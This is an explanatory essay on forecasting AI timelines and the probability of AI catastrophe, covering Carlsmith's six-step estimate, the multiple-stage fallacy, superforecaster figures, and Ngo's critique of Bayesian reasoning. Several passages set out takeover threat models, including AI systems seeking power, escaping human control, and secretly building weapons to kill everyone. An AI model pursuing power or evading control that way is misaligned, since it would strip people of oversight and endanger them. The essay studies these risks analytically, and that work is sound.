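The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some of the best-known evidence on people who rely on a single way of thinking. Over roughly two decades, he asked 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to forecast events, and he reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth staying about the same, rising or falling, and the experts gave each a probability. They gave more than 80,000 probabilities in total.

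Tetlock also gave the forecasters a questionnaire about how they thought. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called those who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-range predictions about their own specialities, where they had the most material to defend their big idea.

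This is a warning to people who see the whole future of AI through one idea, such as that intelligence always takes over or that new technologies always spread slowly. But Tetlock didn't assign people to a style of thinking, so the difference may partly reflect other traits. He also found that neither group clearly outperformed crude statistical rules, such as extending the recent trend. Such a rule also relies on one idea, but it does well where there are long records of similar cases. Unlike a hedgehog, it has no way to explain away a failure. The time horizon had eleven data points and no earlier case of AI automating research, so a curve drawn through it has much less support than Tetlock's rules did.

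### Averaging over several models

A forecaster who doesn't trust any one model can average several. She weights each by how likely she thinks it is to be right, multiplies each model's probability by its weight, and adds up the results. If three models give a milestone an 80%, 40% and 10% chance by 2030, and she weights them at 50%, 30% and 20%, her answer is 54%. To forecast a date, she does the same for each year. The combined distribution reflects the disagreement between the models as well as the uncertainty within each, so it is usually wider than the typical model's.

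Averaging also protects against faults that affect only one model. The earlier model put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and had an 80% chance of being sound. If a second, equally trustworthy model also gives 1%, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are faulty is only 4%. If the risk in that case is still 20%, the forecaster's credence in catastrophe falls from 4.8% to about 1.8%. Ord and colleagues make the same point about independent arguments, which can reduce the chance of error but never eliminate it.

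The benefit almost disappears if the models share a doubtful assumption. Suppose each model still has a 20% chance of being faulty, but 15 percentage points of that come from one shared assumption. The chance that both are faulty is then about 15%, and the credence falls only to 3.9%. A hundred more models with the same assumption could not bring the credence below 3.8%, even though they would all agree.

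The three methods in the August 2026 update have this problem. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods, based on time horizons, programmers' productivity and revenue, gave such similar dates. Each uses different data, and he chose the inputs before calculating the dates. But all three feed into the same larger model of how computing power and research turn into better AI, and the same few people chose the inputs for each. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the productivity method before choosing his inputs for it. All three methods would also be wrong if the last part of a programmer's job turned out to be much harder to automate than the trends suggest.

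A model from another group is a better check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The simpler model's median date for AI doing more than 99% of the work of AI research and development is late 2032. Its builder had fewer opportunities to steer the result because there were fewer numbers to choose, but had to leave out more of what might matter. This model also assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so it does not account for possible shortages of money, electricity or chips.

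Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. None of the three methods includes government limits or an agreement between companies to slow down, so no weighting of the methods can account for either. Suppose a forecaster accepts a 60% chance of some milestone by 2028 on that assumption. If she thinks a deliberate slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 20%, her overall forecast should be 48%.

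## Probabilities of AI catastrophe built from chains of argument

Nobody can extend a trend toward human extinction, so people who want to justify a p(doom) usually argue for it in steps. They list what would have to happen, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

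The formula is always true, but whether it gives a good forecast depends on the numbers used and on whether the outcome could happen another way.

### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it is that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which loosely means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can realistically be. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

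| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
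| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives a 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if such systems exist, people have strong reasons to build them, and safe ones are much harder to make. His probability that all three conditions hold and the damage follows is 13.5%.

He rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

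Small changes to the inputs can double a result like this. If each of the first five figures is ten percentage points higher, the answer is 12.0%, and if each is ten points lower, it is 1.8%. Few people would claim to know any of the five to within ten points. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

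The inputs also go out of date. Someone who is now certain that companies will be able to build such systems by 2070 should replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%. If she is also certain about the incentives, the result is 9.9%.

Other people who used the same six steps got very different answers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Writing the argument out in steps did not make their estimates converge, but it showed which steps they disagreed about.

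### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of a series of steps tend to get answers that are much too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his reasons: people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages before Trump won it.

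Failing to update the later probabilities in a chain can make the final estimate far too low. Suppose a disaster requires four separate safeguards to fail, and there is a 50% chance that the world is badly prepared. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing in a badly prepared world and a 10% chance in a well-prepared one. Taken alone, each therefore has a 50% chance of failing, and a forecaster who multiplies the four 50% chances together gets 6.25%. The right answer is 33%, because each failure makes it more likely that the world is badly prepared, which raises the probabilities for the second, third and fourth safeguards to 82%, 89% and 90%.

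In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares quantified the complaint about middling probabilities. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one about 50%, and so end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

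Carlsmith acknowledged all these biases in the report, but pointed out that forecasters who use fewer steps, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he redid the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If he had just been giving each step a probability near 50%, halving the number of steps should have raised the answer about eightfold. This check is weak, though, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

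In his replies to Soares, he added that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. The skill is in choosing steps that match the real uncertainties and identifying any connections between them. He thought there were few strong connections in this case, since the difficulty of making AI safe has little to do with when it arrives or how well governments respond. He did consider raising his probability of humanity losing power, because most scenarios in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be ones in which it can do far worse.

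Kaufman defends the method more generally. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying together the shares who get through each stage, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure those shares, while most of Carlsmith's steps have never happened.

The best evidence on whether multiplying the steps' probabilities lowers the final estimate comes from superforecasters. Good Judgment had a group of them estimate the probability of each of the six steps and the probability that all six are true. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They appear here beside his own estimates and those of two of his reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the philosopher David Thorstad.

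| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
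| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters' direct answer was about five times what their figures for the steps imply. Other routes to catastrophe can't explain the gap, because the direct question was also about all six steps being true. The gap looks like the bias Yudkowsky described, but it could also arise because the superforecasters' figures are medians, and multiplying the medians for each step doesn't always give the median overall probability. Suppose three people estimate two steps, one giving 60% and 10%, another 10% and 60%, and the last 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, which implies 1% overall, but two of the three people's own estimates imply 6%. Medians can't explain why Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 1.5 times the product of his figures for the steps, because those figures come from one person. He had told Carlsmith that he was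 worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

The superforecasters thought the early steps were more likely than Carlsmith did and the later ones much less likely. They gave AI only a 5% chance of taking power from humanity even if it had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Their 40% for the last step is partly a moral judgement about whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. If they had used Carlsmith's 95% for that step, their figures would multiply to 0.5%.

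Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters' view. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, had already assumed that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and noted that their record is less proven on long-range questions.

### How descriptions change probabilities

Psychologists have studied how dividing a possibility into parts affects people's estimates of its probability, but the parts have mostly been alternatives, any one of which would be enough, rather than steps that must all happen. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

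On the short list, those extra conditions belong under "none of the above", so naming them should not change the total for all conditions other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. But the average total rose from 50% to 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

The researchers also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, leave but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% even though only one of the outcomes can happen.

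Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that such results arise because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Spelling out the forms a possibility could take makes it seem more likely, and spelling out the alternatives makes it seem less likely. Karmarkar (2022) cites similar findings for product failures, financial audits and trial verdicts.

By this account, Carlsmith's format should make catastrophe seem less likely, because each step draws attention to a separate way of avoiding it. The AI might not be feasible, nobody might want it, or it might be easy to control. A list of ways AI could kill everyone should have the opposite effect, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* calls this the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. A forecaster who gives each of ten independent routes to catastrophe a 5% chance gets a total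 of about 40%. If the right figure for each route is 1%, the total should be just under 10%.

Asking for the probability of survival as well won't reveal the problem, because people can give consistent answers about two opposite outcomes even when a more detailed description of either would change their answer. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students in Toronto how likely the heart attack patient was to survive his hospital stay, and another group how likely he was to die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The researchers advise doctors to describe the alternatives in as much detail as the possibility they have in mind. For AI, that means anyone who writes a detailed story of disaster should write equally detailed stories in which disaster doesn't happen, and anyone who writes detailed stories of success should write equally detailed stories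 of failure.

### The case for near-certain disaster

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build AI far more capable than people, it will almost certainly kill everyone. They don't claim to know how it would happen, because they think an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can predict the moves when a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, but the beginner will almost certainly lose, because nearly every possible game ends that way.

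Soares gave figures for Carlsmith's three-step version: 85% that the systems arrive by 2070, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 95% that the unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was probably too low. Most of the remaining 23% is the chance that the systems don't arrive by 2070. If they arrive by then, his figures imply about a 90% chance of catastrophe.

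He starts from the idea that intelligence is the main thing an AI system would need to overpower humanity. Such a system could earn money online, hire people for physical work and design weapons, such as microscopic machines that spread unnoticed before killing everyone at once. If it didn't care about people, it would have many destructive options, while people would have the much more delicate task of stopping every dangerous system without causing a disaster themselves. He also doubts that training can reliably produce the goals developers want, because evolution selected humans for having descendants and they still invented condoms to avoid pregnancy.

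Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions all being met. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland similarly argues, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that avoiding one catastrophe isn't enough, because humanity has to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

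Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if one of Soares's conditions fails. For example, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and 20% likely otherwise, the probability of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%. Listing requirements for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger, just as listing requirements for catastrophe can understate it.

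Much of the disagreement is about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a large disaster that humanity survives probably won't come first. If one did, he expects people to waste the warning, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about $10 trillion without ending risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling but points to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

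### Shared premises and the limits of "in the limit"

The chess comparison works because many games confirm that grandmasters beat beginners. Without such a record, an argument from many routes is only as strong as the assumptions the routes share. If ten independent routes each have a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But suppose that all ten require AI systems to develop dangerous goals that people can't correct, and that this is 60% likely. If each route independently has a 50% chance once AI systems have such goals, each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 60%, and adding more routes can't raise it above that.

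So the case for being nearly certain of catastrophe depends on being nearly certain of the shared premises. One reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith found many of the reasons for expecting dangerous goals plausible, but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of them. These reasons concern systems that nobody yet knew how to build, and rest largely on intuitions and loose analogies with evolution. The reader added that such uncertainty should rule out strong confidence in either direction.

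In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, objects to reasoning "in the limit". He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce one. But he doesn't think this shows how dangerous the systems of the next decade or two will be, and he expects dangers to appear first in milder forms. He also isn't sure which of the classic worries still apply, since many of the arguments for them date from before modern AI, when researchers imagined systems that worked quite differently.

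This objection is stronger the further away the limit is. If AI systems soon outperform the best human researchers and speed up their own development, people may have little time to see milder dangers and respond. Sempere's point still counts against concluding that the next system will defeat us just because a perfect planner would.

Sempere also distrusts the balance of published arguments. People who hear the case for AI doom and think it is nonsense will rarely spend years refuting it, so those who write about it are mostly people it convinced. Carlsmith had the same worry about his own friends and colleagues. This selection effect doesn't show that they are wrong, since most people who write at length in defence of evolution also believe in it. Selection can also favour optimism, because people convinced that advanced AI would kill everyone are less likely to take jobs building it.

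Sempere puts the chance of doom at around 10% and thinks an estimate of 70% or more within our lifetimes is probably incorrect. He admits that he is partly arguing against his own imperfect memory of what people around MIRI believed between 2016 and 2019. He thinks the low probability from Carlsmith's method may come partly from bias and partly from the fact that a catastrophe requires several things to happen.

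### Near-zero estimates

Estimates close to zero need as much support as estimates close to 100%, but a chain of steps toward doom can make them look modest. Six steps at 22% each multiply to about 0.01%, although none of the six numbers looks extreme. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99%, each of the six steps would have to be about 99.998% likely, which looks absurd. If the six steps are requirements for survival instead, 22% for each gives a 99.99% chance of doom, and near-certain safety becomes the estimate that looks absurd.

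Yann LeCun's claim that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust is strong, even without a figure. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI would have no urge to dominate anyone, because that urge comes from evolution and AI systems never had to evolve. This is a good reply to people who assume that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but it doesn't answer the argument Carlsmith examined, in which an AI system seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal. If someone is 90% sure that LeCun is right and would put the risk at 5% if he is wrong, her overall estimate can't be below 0.5%.

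In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad addresses the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He sets out five challenges to the theorems that people cite to show that AI agents with a wide range of goals would seek power. If he is right, the theorems support the claim much less than its defenders suppose. But AI agents might still seek power even if the theorems don't prove that they will.

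His estimate as a reviewer, 0.00002%, is about one in five million. It includes a 0.1% chance that safe systems are much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power. Multiplying these numbers assumes that he would still trust his judgement about the loss of power after learning that he had been very wrong about safety. If he would then raise the 0.5% to 20%, his total would be forty times higher. The possibility that the whole argument is faulty, which is also important for small risks from particle colliders, matters even more. If there is a 1% chance that he has badly misjudged the problem, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total is about 0.05%, roughly 2,500 times his figure.

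The superforecasters' 1% is far less extreme, but it leaves out much of the danger they saw. They thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was 40% likely by 2070, and that if it arrived by then, it had a 6% chance of escaping control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these answers imply a risk of at least 2.4%. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1%, because the higher figure covers a later date and more kinds of catastrophe.

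### "Dissolving" the risk

If nobody knows the right probability for each step, a forecaster can use a range of values instead of a single number. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. Bates drew a value for each of Carlsmith's steps at random from people's estimates, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a distribution of possible risks. The headline figure was about 1.6%. According to Bates, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, which is why Bates warns that "means are misleading".

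Suppose catastrophe requires four steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are sixteen equally likely combinations. The risk is below 1% in eleven of them, but it is 66% in the one where every step is 90% likely. The average risk is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of that comes from that one combination.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds from all the draws and then takes a root, giving extreme values much less influence than they have in an ordinary average. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.7%, six times as high and inside the 7% to 35% range that the Future Fund had treated as reasonable.

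The ordinary average is correct for a person who wants a single credence. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, her credence should be 20.5%. In 200 situations like hers, about 100 would carry a 1% risk and 100 a 40% risk, so she should expect 41 catastrophes. The geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6%, which would mean expecting about 15 catastrophes.

A related objection is that geometric averages of probabilities may not add up to 100%. The geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%, and it is the same for the opposite event, so the two add up to about 20%. Bates avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 50% for both. But the problem returns with three possible outcomes. If one forecast is 98%, 1% and 1%, and another is 1%, 98% and 1%, averaging the odds for each outcome this way gives 41.3%, 41.3% and 1%, which add up to 83.6%.

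Geometric averaging can be appropriate for combining different people's forecasts. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* called the geometric mean of odds a good default, with exceptions, when the forecasters are equally well informed. Those forecasters are all trying to answer the same question, whereas the possible worlds in Bates's calculation are different cases that might be true. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true has to weight the dangerous ones by how likely they are.

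The average risk also depends on how the steps are connected. In the example with four steps, suppose the right probabilities are, with equal chance, either all 10% or all 90%, because each depends on how well prepared the world is. The average risk then rises from 6.25% to 33%. Carlsmith noted that sampling from ranges for his own steps failed to capture some correlations of this sort. A simulation that draws each step's probability separately will understate the average risk if the right probabilities tend to be high or low together.

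## Reasoning with propositions and reasoning with models

Each of Carlsmith's six steps is a proposition, a sentence that is either true or false, and so is the claim behind any p(doom). In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that reasoning with propositions is a poor way to think about complicated things that nobody understands well. He criticises Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner gives each proposition a credence, keeps her credences consistent with the rules of probability, and updates them by Bayes' rule. This rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the strength of the evidence.

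Most rivals of Bayesianism accept that reasoning should be about propositions, which are sentences that are simply true or false. Frequentists, for example, accept this but reject the idea that probabilities are degrees of belief. Ngo rejects the focus on propositions itself. He therefore thinks nobody should be very confident about superintelligence, because nobody has a sophisticated model of it.

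### Sentences that are true in a sense

Ngo begins with ordinary sentences that are neither quite true nor quite false. Whether a house is "large" depends on the cutoff one chooses. A shop described as "500 metres away" may be 480 metres away. He borrows another example from the writer David Chapman, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, and then learns that the water is in the cells of an eggplant.

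Forecasts about AI are full of words that can be understood in more than one way. Suppose AI systems ran every company and ministry, but people could still vote to switch them off. "Humanity has lost power" would then be true in one sense and false in another. The organisers of LEAP had the same problem with "rapid" progress, so they asked experts to predict the result of a vote on whether progress had been rapid.

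One response is to give sentences a degree of truth between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic. A degree of truth differs from a credence because it can be less than 1 even when all the relevant facts are known. If a man has a few hairs left, "he is bald" is only mostly true, even if we know exactly how much hair he has. Ngo doesn't recommend fuzzy logic, which he says has few of the appealing properties of ordinary logic. He also admits he can't define what makes one sentence truer than another by a given amount.

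### The Earth as a sphere

Ngo thinks degrees of truth make more sense for whole models than for individual propositions. The proposition "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true. But every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so the proposition implies that the Earth has no mountains. Ordinary logic guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are completely true, so mostly true premises can lead to a false conclusion.

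Someone who treats the sphere as a model can avoid the problem by separating what is true inside the model from how well the model fits the Earth. Inside the model, all points on the surface are equally far from the centre. On the real Earth, the distance varies from about 6,357 km at the poles to about 6,384 km at the top of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. A sphere with a radius of 6,371 km is therefore never wrong by more than a quarter of 1%. That is accurate enough for many astronomical calculations but useless for locating mountains. A flat Earth is a much worse model, although "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is a sphere" are both false if taken strictly.

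Scientific theories are similar. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be entirely true, but it is closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics, which is much closer than Aristotle's. Someone asked for her credence that each theory is exactly true would answer near zero for all three, and those credences wouldn't reflect how much closer to the truth some of the theories are than others.

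Ngo adds that much of what people know, such as what a friend is like or how liquids flow, is hard to put into sentences. A credence in one isolated sentence therefore gives little idea of how much understanding it reflects. He complains that people have no principled way to distinguish credences based on deep, rigorous models from those based on vague speculation.

Suppose a surgeon and a futurist each give something a 10% chance. The surgeon bases her estimate on 1,000 similar operations, 100 of which led to the complication, so one more complication would raise it only to about 10.1%. The futurist might double his estimate after one good conversation.

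Models can also mislead people who use them where they don't apply. Coverage Critic (2019) raises the concern that effective altruists rely on abstract models far more than most people do, and make too little effort to ask when those models stop being appropriate. In one of the blog's examples, Euclidean geometry is excellent for calculating the area of a football field but would give the wrong area for a continent, because the Earth isn't flat.

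### Strong evidence is common

Ngo says the popular idea that strong evidence is common helps people justify confident claims about superintelligence. The idea comes from *Strong evidence is common*, by the AI alignment researcher Mark Xu. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he told them. Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had that name were at best one to a million. Afterwards, Xu guesses, the listener would have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". His answer had changed the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

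People receive evidence like this all the time. Xu's other examples include a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who says he can juggle. He warns that working through Bayes' rule explicitly may bias people toward middling probabilities. If Xu's listener had refused to let one remark change the odds by more than a factor of 100, she would still have put the odds at 1 to 10,000 after he told her his name.

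The argument has some force when applied to AI. Suppose someone starts by giving doom a 10% chance and ends at Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The odds of doom have gone from 1:9 to 9,999:1, a factor of about 90,000. That takes about 16 bits of evidence, far fewer than Xu's listener got from an introduction. Going from 10% down to 0.01% takes about 10 bits. So it isn't enough to object that an extreme probability would need very strong evidence, because very strong evidence exists.

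But most evidence is much weaker than an introduction. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, someone asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. His answer provides about one bit of evidence, because an evil person would probably say no too. Xu's introduction was strong evidence only because people with other names almost never claim to be Mark Xu. His listener knew that from a lifetime of introductions, so in Ngo's terms she had a good model of how people answer when asked their name.

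Xu's page also quotes Marcello Herreshoff's objection that very strong evidence usually makes an improbable idea worth considering, and much less often makes a plausible idea nearly certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. Inspecting a stranger's licence could then not make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the stranger's name, because a thief's licence looks the same as a real one.

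There is a similar limit on how far an argument about AI should move a forecast. Suppose that if doom weren't coming, there would still be a 1% chance of the case for doom looking as convincing as it does. The case can then raise the odds of doom by a factor of 100 at most, which takes someone from 10% to about 92%. For the case to take them to 99.99%, that chance would have to be at most about 1 in 90,000. Few arguments about unprecedented events are that reliable, whether they conclude that doom is nearly certain or that safety is.

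Adding more arguments doesn't help much if they share premises. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, says in the same discussion that ignoring such connections is a major cause of overconfidence.

Nobody has yet found an observation about AI that is nearly as informative as a name. The 22 sceptics and concerned participants searched for questions that would settle their disagreement and found none that would narrow it much.

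### How updating can lead to certainty about a falsehood

Ngo accepts that Bayesianism works in the special case where people already have all the relevant hypotheses, only one of them is exactly true, and they just have to choose. Science rarely meets these conditions. He remarks that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit of evidence about how to unify general relativity with quantum physics, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. About 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive. But physicists don't have a list of candidate theories that includes the right one, and they spend most of their effort constructing candidates.

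A coin can show what happens when the truth isn't on the list. Suppose a forecaster considers two models, one in which the coin lands heads 40% of the time and one in which it lands heads 70% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. In fact the coin is fair. For one head and one tail, the 40% model gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the 70% model gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After 100 tosses with the expected 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 40% model are

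(0.24 ÷ 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 794 to 1.

She is now 99.87% sure of a false model, although she has applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule only compares the models she supplied, and the 40% model is closer to the truth than the 70% one. Her credences must add up to 100% however badly both models fit, so she can't tell from them that both are wrong. If she continued to 1,000 tosses and got 500 heads, she would be practically certain of the 40% model, but a coin that landed heads 40% of the time would produce at least 500 heads only about once in ten billion tries.

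She could also become certain of a falsehood by luck. If the coin were fair and her candidates were 40% and 60% heads, they would be equally wrong, and chance would determine which one she came to believe. The coin could easily land heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses, which would give odds of about 400 quadrillion to one for the 60% model. Someone else with a fair coin might get 4,950 heads and be just as sure of the 40% model.

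The usual remedy is to include a candidate for "something else". Suppose the forecaster gives the 40% and 70% models 49.5% each, and reserves 1% for the possibility that the coin has some other rate of heads, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If half the tosses land heads, her credences change like this:

| Tosses | 40% model | 70% model | Some other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
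| 100 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 3% | Almost 0% | 97% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

This works for a coin because every coin has some rate of heads, so she can calculate how likely the tosses would be if both of her original models were wrong. Nobody can do the same for AI, because it is unclear what evidence to expect if every current theory of superintelligence is wrong. She also needed several hundred tosses, and after 100 she was still 98% sure of something false. Forecasters of extinction can't observe even one outcome and then update. Averaging over several models won't help them either if all the models are wrong in the same way.

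When every candidate model is false, it isn't clear what a credence in one of them means. Jesse Clifton, in a comment on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, cites two proposals: the credence could be the probability that the model is closer to the truth than its rivals, or the model's probability if one of the candidates were true. Clifton sees no clear reason to base decisions on either. The coin forecaster could be right that the 40% model is closer to the truth and still lose money by betting on it. She would pay almost $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the next toss lands tails, when a fair price is $50.

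People who use Bayesian methods know about problems of this kind. In *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021) list weaknesses in their own arguments for Bayesian inference, some in the mathematical justifications and others that arise in practice when people build models. Cole Wyeth, who at first defended the Bayesian picture against Ngo, later became less confident that a reasoner who is part of the world can ever have the true hypothesis among those she considers. He still endorses the Bayesian approach where people can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

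### Vague claims inside a larger model

The highest-voted reply to Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* came from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He agrees that the problems are real but thinks degrees of truth are a step in the wrong direction. If a shop "500 metres away" is really 480 metres away, the useful fact is that the error is 20 metres, and a degree of truth doesn't provide it. When people use "large" differently in different contexts, the interesting question is which meaning they intend, and a single score for how true the sentence is doesn't answer it.

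Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says "humanity will be extinct in 100 years". The friend may never have considered futures in which genetic engineering has turned people into a different species, or in which everyone has become a computer program or is frozen and awaiting revival. If she hasn't, Ngo argues, there is no fact about whether these futures would count as extinction in her sentence.

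Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of the sentence as an unknown quantity in a larger model of the world. The friend's words, the context and her later explanations are evidence about it. Some uncertainty may remain even for someone who knows every physical fact about the world, and Wentworth thinks this is acceptable. He compares it to estimating the temperature of a gas in a simple statistical model, where a Bayesian who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature.

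Suppose a listener thinks it 70% likely that by "extinction" his friend means everyone dying and leaving no successors, which he considers 5% likely. He thinks it 30% likely that she also counts a future in which engineered or digital descendants replace people, and he gives extinction in that broader sense a 25% chance. His credence in her sentence is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 11%. The calculation is sound, but anyone who hears only the 11% doesn't learn the 5% and 25% estimates, which are the ones that matter. So Wentworth's method can assign a probability to a vague claim, but the result can still be uninformative in the way Ngo complains about.

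In a later review of his own essay, Ngo said that this exchange hadn't changed his mind much, because vagueness, unlike uncertainty, doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose someone expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" by giving it a credence of 80% to 90%. Since all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, they must also give at least 80% to the claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is plainly false.

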